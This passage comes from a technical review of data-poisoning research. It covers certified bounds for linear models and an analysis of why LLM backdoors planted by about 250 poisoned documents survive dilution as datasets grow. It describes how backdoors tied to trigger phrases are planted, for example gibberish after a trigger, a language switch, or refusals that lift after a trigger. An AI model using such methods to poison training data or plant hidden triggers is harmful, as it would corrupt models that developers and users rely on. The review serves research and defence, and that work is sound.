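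The lower limit also has a weakness as a safety guarantee because it assumes that the final classifier fits every training label. Ordinary training leaves some errors when the classes overlap, so a developer's model might misclassify the target after fewer flips than the limit, or after none.

### A bound that attacks nearly reach

The narrowest gap outside these very small cases comes from a problem with only two parameters. Some databases find a record by using a straight line, fitted to the existing keys, to predict the record's position in a sorted list from its key. An attacker can slow down searches by inserting new keys that make the line fit badly. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) studies an attacker who may insert a limited number of new whole-number keys between the smallest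 and largest existing ones.

They derive their upper limit the way Steinhardt and colleagues derive their certificate, by fixing a model before the attacker chooses the poison. They fix only the slope of the line, and they let the attacker insert the same key more than once. For any given slope, the worst poison is then either on a single key or at the two ends of the list, so there are few cases to check.

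With 1,000 existing keys, a simple attack that inserts one key at a time always reached at least 80% of the limit, and 97% on average. For lists of 50 keys and up to five insertions, Sato and colleagues could compute the best attack exactly, and the limit was never more than 9.2% above it. One reason for the close match is that the attacker wants a large average error over all keys, including the inserted ones, so the loss on the poison counts as damage. In the certificate for classifiers, that loss raised the limit without counting as damage.

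### Why the proofs stop short of large networks

The certificate for linear models requires training to find the parameters with the lowest loss on the mixed data. Neural network training is not guaranteed to find them. Poison could steer it into a poor local minimum, where the total loss is higher than at the *w* chosen in advance, and the second step of the inequality then fails. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their limits do not hold for losses with such local minima, although the method may still be useful for generating attacks.

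Other researchers analyze the training run instead of the minimum. After every step, they compute a range for each parameter that includes every value the attacker could have caused. Together, the ranges also include combinations of values that no single poison set could produce, and this excess carries over into the next step. If the ranges grew by 1% per step, they would be about 21,000 times as wide after 1,000 steps. Sosnin and colleagues tried existing methods of this kind on their small datasets, and the guaranteed accuracy was 0% in every setting. They note that earlier studies had used larger datasets, where changing a few examples matters less.

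Exact methods don't accumulate this excess, but their optimisation problem grows with both the length of training and the size of the network. Each ReLU unit needs a yes-or-no variable each time it processes an image, to record whether the unit is on. A single layer of 128 units, trained on 42,000 images for ten epochs, would need almost 54 million of these variables. The largest published case of the method has 320 training examples and no hidden layer.

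Partition voting avoids all of this, because its proof doesn't depend on the details of training. Training need not take much more compute either, since each example goes to only one model. But every prediction requires running all *k* models, and a network that needs a large dataset to be accurate won't learn much from a small part of it. A developer can recover the accuracy by using fewer, larger parts, but this lowers the limit on the guarantee, because *k* models can never certify a prediction against more than about *k*/2 added examples.

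## Does the share or the number of poisoned examples matter as datasets grow?

Each threshold is a fraction of the clean data, so for fixed target parameters the minimum number of poisoned examples grows with the dataset. The table applies two of the lower bounds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 50,000 clean images and to a hypothetical set of 5 million from the same source.

| Target parameters | Lower bound | Poison for 50,000 clean images | Poison for 5 million |
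|---|---|---|---|
| Lower overall accuracy | 33% | 16,500 | 1,650,000 |
| Change one prediction (lowest average bound) | 0.04% | 20 | 2,000 |

The earlier bound on gradient length shows why when it is written as a number of examples. With *B* as the longest gradient a poisoned example can have at the target *q*, it becomes

$$|P|\;\ge\;\frac{1}{B}\,\Big\|\sum_{z\in C}\nabla_w\ell(z;q)\Big\|$$

If *q* stays fixed and new clean examples resemble the old ones, this sum grows in proportion to the clean set. A constant number of poisoned examples can be enough only if the sum stays bounded, which requires target parameters for which additional clean data add little to it. This matters for large language models because they are trained on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

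### The same 250 documents in models of four sizes

Earlier experiments on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token, let the attacker poison a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model size and dataset size, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated the training with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

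The poisoned documents were designed to plant a backdoor, so that the model would produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

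With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Model size and dataset size grew together in most of these comparisons. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out, and this could offset the dilution of the poisoned examples by clean text. The runs with half and double the data separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

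A second set of experiments used a single model, Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers resumed training from a half-trained copy and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. At every rate, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into one batch made the attack less efficient. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned examples, and a batch with many of them uses them up in one step.

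The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. However, most of that clean data consisted of harmless instructions. Refusals of harmful requests are the clean examples that most directly oppose the backdoor, and the researchers always included exactly as many of these as poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated clean data does little to weaken the attack, but it did not test the effect of a hundred times more refusals.

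Anthropic describes the result as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pre-training backdoors survive realistic safety training, or whether more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned examples. When they continued training the Pythia models on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, but they tested only three mixtures, so they draw no conclusion about why.

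### One poisoned example in an unused direction

Researchers have proved that a backdoor in a simple model may take only one poisoned example, whatever the size of the dataset. Hoang showed this for linear models, assuming an attacker who knows all the training data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) removes that assumption. For a linear classifier, the attacker knows only the training method, the number of examples *n*, the maximum length *R* of a clean input, and a limit *b* on the size of the model's scores.

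The developer trains a linear support vector machine without a bias by minimizing

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+a\sum_{(x,y)}\max\big(0,\;1-y\langle w,x\rangle\big)$$

where *a* sets the weight of the loss relative to the penalty. The attacker picks a random direction and adds one example *x*<sub>p</sub> of length *r* in that direction, with the label +1. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most fixed vectors. Let κ be a number that, with high probability, exceeds the absolute cosine of the angle between *x*<sub>p</sub> and every clean input.

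Suppose training ended with the poisoned example still inside the margin, so that ⟨*w*, *x*<sub>p</sub>⟩ is less than 1. At a stationary point, *w* equals *a* times the sum of *x*<sub>p</sub> and the contributions from clean examples. Each clean contribution can reduce the product with *x*<sub>p</sub> by at most *a*κ*Rr*, and therefore

$$\langle w,x_p\rangle\;\ge\;a\,\big(r^2-n\kappa R\,r\big)$$

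If *r* is large enough to make the right-hand side at least 1, the assumption contradicts itself, and training must fit the poisoned example. Solving for *r* gives the length in the theorem:

$$r>\tfrac12\left(n\kappa R+\sqrt{n^2\kappa^2R^2+\frac4a}\right)$$

The trigger then adds *b* times *x*<sub>p</sub> to a test input, which raises the score by at least *b*. Since no clean score is below −*b*, the classifier labels every triggered input +1.

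One poisoned example is still enough as the dataset grows, but it may have to be very large. With *a* = 1, *R* = 1 and κ = 0.1, its length must be about 1,000 for 10,000 clean examples and about 100,000 for a million. If κ is zero, a length just above 1 is enough for either dataset size. κ is zero when the clean data have no component in the attacker's direction, for instance when that direction is a corner pixel that is black in every clean image. Peinemann and colleagues prove that a linear model poisoned in such a direction makes the same predictions on clean data as an unpoisoned one.

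The penalty on large weights complicates this picture. The theorem keeps *a* fixed while the developer adds data, so the penalty matters less and less relative to the total loss. Many developers penalize the average loss instead, which amounts to setting *a* = *a*<sub>0</sub>/*n*. In an unused direction the penalty is then the only thing that opposes the poison, and the same calculation shows that *m* copies of an example of length *r* succeed if

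$$m\;\ge\;\frac{n}{a_0r^2}$$

With *a*<sub>0</sub> = 100 and *r* = 1, the attacker needs 100 copies for 10,000 clean examples and 10,000 copies for a million. If the attacker can't use longer inputs, the required share is constant again, even though no clean example counteracts the attack.

Peinemann and colleagues extend the result to linear regression, if the attacker can also query the poisoned model, and to sufficiently wide ReLU networks, if the attacker knows how quickly the network's output can change near the poisoned example. In tests on image, text and tabular data, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack always succeeded with much shorter poisoned examples than the theorem requires. The paper does not consider whether a filter would catch these examples. An input a thousand times longer than any other is easy to find, and the theorem's trigger is far larger than a small patch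 in the corner of a picture.

### How overall quality falls with the share

Backdoor experiments measure how a model behaves after the trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, instead measure how much worse a language model becomes on ordinary text as the poisoned share λ rises, using the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ.

Their first result applies when the loss is smooth and training reaches a minimum with positive curvature in every direction. If the same kind of poison is used at every share, a small poisoned share λ moves the parameters by an amount proportional to λ. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises in proportion to λ². For example, in the model that estimates an average, if the clean numbers average 0 and every poisoned number is 10, the estimate is 10λ. The clean loss then rises by 50λ², so halving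 the share cuts that increase to a quarter.

This fall happens only with some kinds of poison. An attacker who can make the poisoned values larger as their share shrinks avoids it altogether. Attackers have less room to do this with text, because a document has no pixel values to scale up.

In their language-model experiments, Halder and colleagues found that Δ roughly followed *K*λ<sup>*a*</sup>, where *K* is a constant and *a* is not a whole number. No smooth model of the kind just described can produce such an exponent, so they looked for a different model that could.

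Their solvable model is a linear regression with *P* parameters and *D* examples. Each example carries information about only one parameter. Some clean examples are far larger than the rest, and the probability that an example's size exceeds *t* is *t*<sup>−*q*</sup>, where *q* is a number greater than 1, not a target. The developer clips extreme values at a level *T*. A higher *T* preserves more information from rare, large examples but also lets poisoned labels shift the result further. The developer picks the *T* that minimizes the combined error from these two effects for the given share of poison.

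The outcome depends on how many examples there are per parameter. If *P* and *D* grow together, each parameter has only a few clean examples. Most parameters receive no poison, but one that does moves by an amount proportional to *T*. The proportion of parameters hit is itself proportional to λ, so the excess error has the form

$$K_1T^{-q}+K_2\lambda T^2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{smallest error}\;\propto\;\lambda^{q/(q+2)}$$

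If there are many examples per parameter, every parameter receives some poison, heavily diluted by clean data. Each one moves by only λ*T*, and the error is

$$\big(K_3T^{-(q-1)}+K_4\lambda T\big)^2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{smallest error}\;\propto\;\lambda^{2-2/q}$$

The table compares the two cases with the smooth one. The last column shows what happens if the dataset grows a hundredfold but the number of poisoned examples stays the same, so their share falls to a hundredth of what it was.

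| Setting | Exponent, *q* = 2 | Exponent, *q* = 4 | Damage after a hundredfold dilution, *q* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples per parameter | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1/10 |
| Many examples per parameter | 1 | 1.5 | 1/100 |
| Smooth loss | 2 | 2 | 1/10,000 |

Simulations of the regression matched both predicted exponents for values of *q* between 1.5 and 4. In this theory, a fixed number of poisoned examples does less harm to overall quality as the dataset grows. This holds in every row, although the harm falls much more slowly in the first.

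### The test on language models

Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 8.7 billion to 39.9 billion tokens, and compared each poisoned model with a clean one trained the same way. Their poison, similar to that of Souly and colleagues, consisted of conversations in which a trigger preceded random text or a switch to French. Poisoned examples made up a larger share of the training data than in attack-focused work. The power law is based only on perplexities measured on clean text.

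Perplexity rose with the poisoned share λ for both kinds of poison. The exponent and the constant *K* both changed during training and tended to be higher for larger models. A higher *K* increases the damage, but a higher exponent makes it shrink faster as λ falls, so the trend doesn't establish whether larger models are more fragile at the tiny shares a real attacker might control.

To connect the regression with language models, Halder and colleagues argue that a limited training time acts like clipping. In a direction where the loss has curvature *h*, training for a time *t* multiplies the gradient by

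$$\frac{1-e^{-ht}}{h}$$

This is the continuous version of the factor for truncated training in back-gradient optimisation, and *t* acts as the clipping level because the factor never exceeds it. If a network has enough nearly flat directions, the balance between what it has not yet learned from clean data and what it has learned from the poison can produce a fractional exponent. Halder and colleagues' measurements on a 168-million-parameter model suggest that there are many such directions. But the argument also assumes that the clean signal and the poison are spread over these directions according to particular power laws, and that training stops near the time when the two effects balance. They present this as a plausible mechanism and say that they have not tested several of the assumptions.

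### Why a backdoor can escape dilution

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters, while the threshold and the work of Halder and colleagues suggest that the share does. The most likely explanation is that clean data counteract one of the two kinds of damage much more than the other. This is an inference, since neither group gives it as the reason for the near-constant count.

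Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so a model that writes gibberish after the trigger can still predict ordinary text as well as a clean model does. Adding billions of clean tokens therefore creates little gradient against the backdoor, and the sum over clean examples in the bound at the start of this section stays small. The attacker needs enough poisoned examples for the model to learn to associate the trigger with gibberish, and there is no obvious reason for that number to grow with the dataset. By contrast, every new clean example counteracts an attack meant to worsen performance on ordinary text or lower an image classifier's overall accuracy.

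Part of this is proven for linear models, because the required length of the single poisoned example depends on how far the clean data extend in its direction. Peinemann and colleagues also cite earlier work that identified a key feature of successful backdoors, which is that their gradients are perpendicular to those of the ordinary task. The evidence for language models is less direct. The Pythia backdoor weakened slowly under clean training, which suggests that clean text counteracts it a little, perhaps because the parameters that respond to the trigger also serve other purposes.

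Researchers could test this explanation with a trigger phrase that occurs naturally in one of every million documents. A dataset of 10 million documents would contain about ten clean uses of the phrase, and a dataset of a billion would contain about 1,000. Each clean use trains the model to continue normally after the phrase. If the explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should start to grow with the dataset once there are enough clean uses to counteract the poisoned ones.

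Needing a near-constant number of poisoned examples is also compatible with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, under which the number that can be tolerated can grow with the dataset, because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence and Souly and colleagues trained their models without such a defence.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how much an attacker could lower a large language model's general ability with poison designed for that purpose. Halder and colleagues come closest, but they did not optimise their poison to harm performance on clean text, so an attack optimised to do so might cause far more damage with the same share of poisoned data. Gradient Canceling adjusts pixels continuously, but an attacker using it on a language model would have to choose whole tokens and match a gradient with billions of entries.

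It is also unknown how small the poisoned share can get before the fitted power law fails. Halder and colleagues warn that a different exponent may apply when λ is very small, and call for more experiments at such values. The 250 poisoned documents used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model made up less than two millionths of its training data.

A direct test would train models on increasing amounts of clean data plus a fixed number of optimised poison documents, and measure each model's perplexity on clean text. A second series would keep the poisoned share fixed instead. The test would also need models of at least two sizes, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model.
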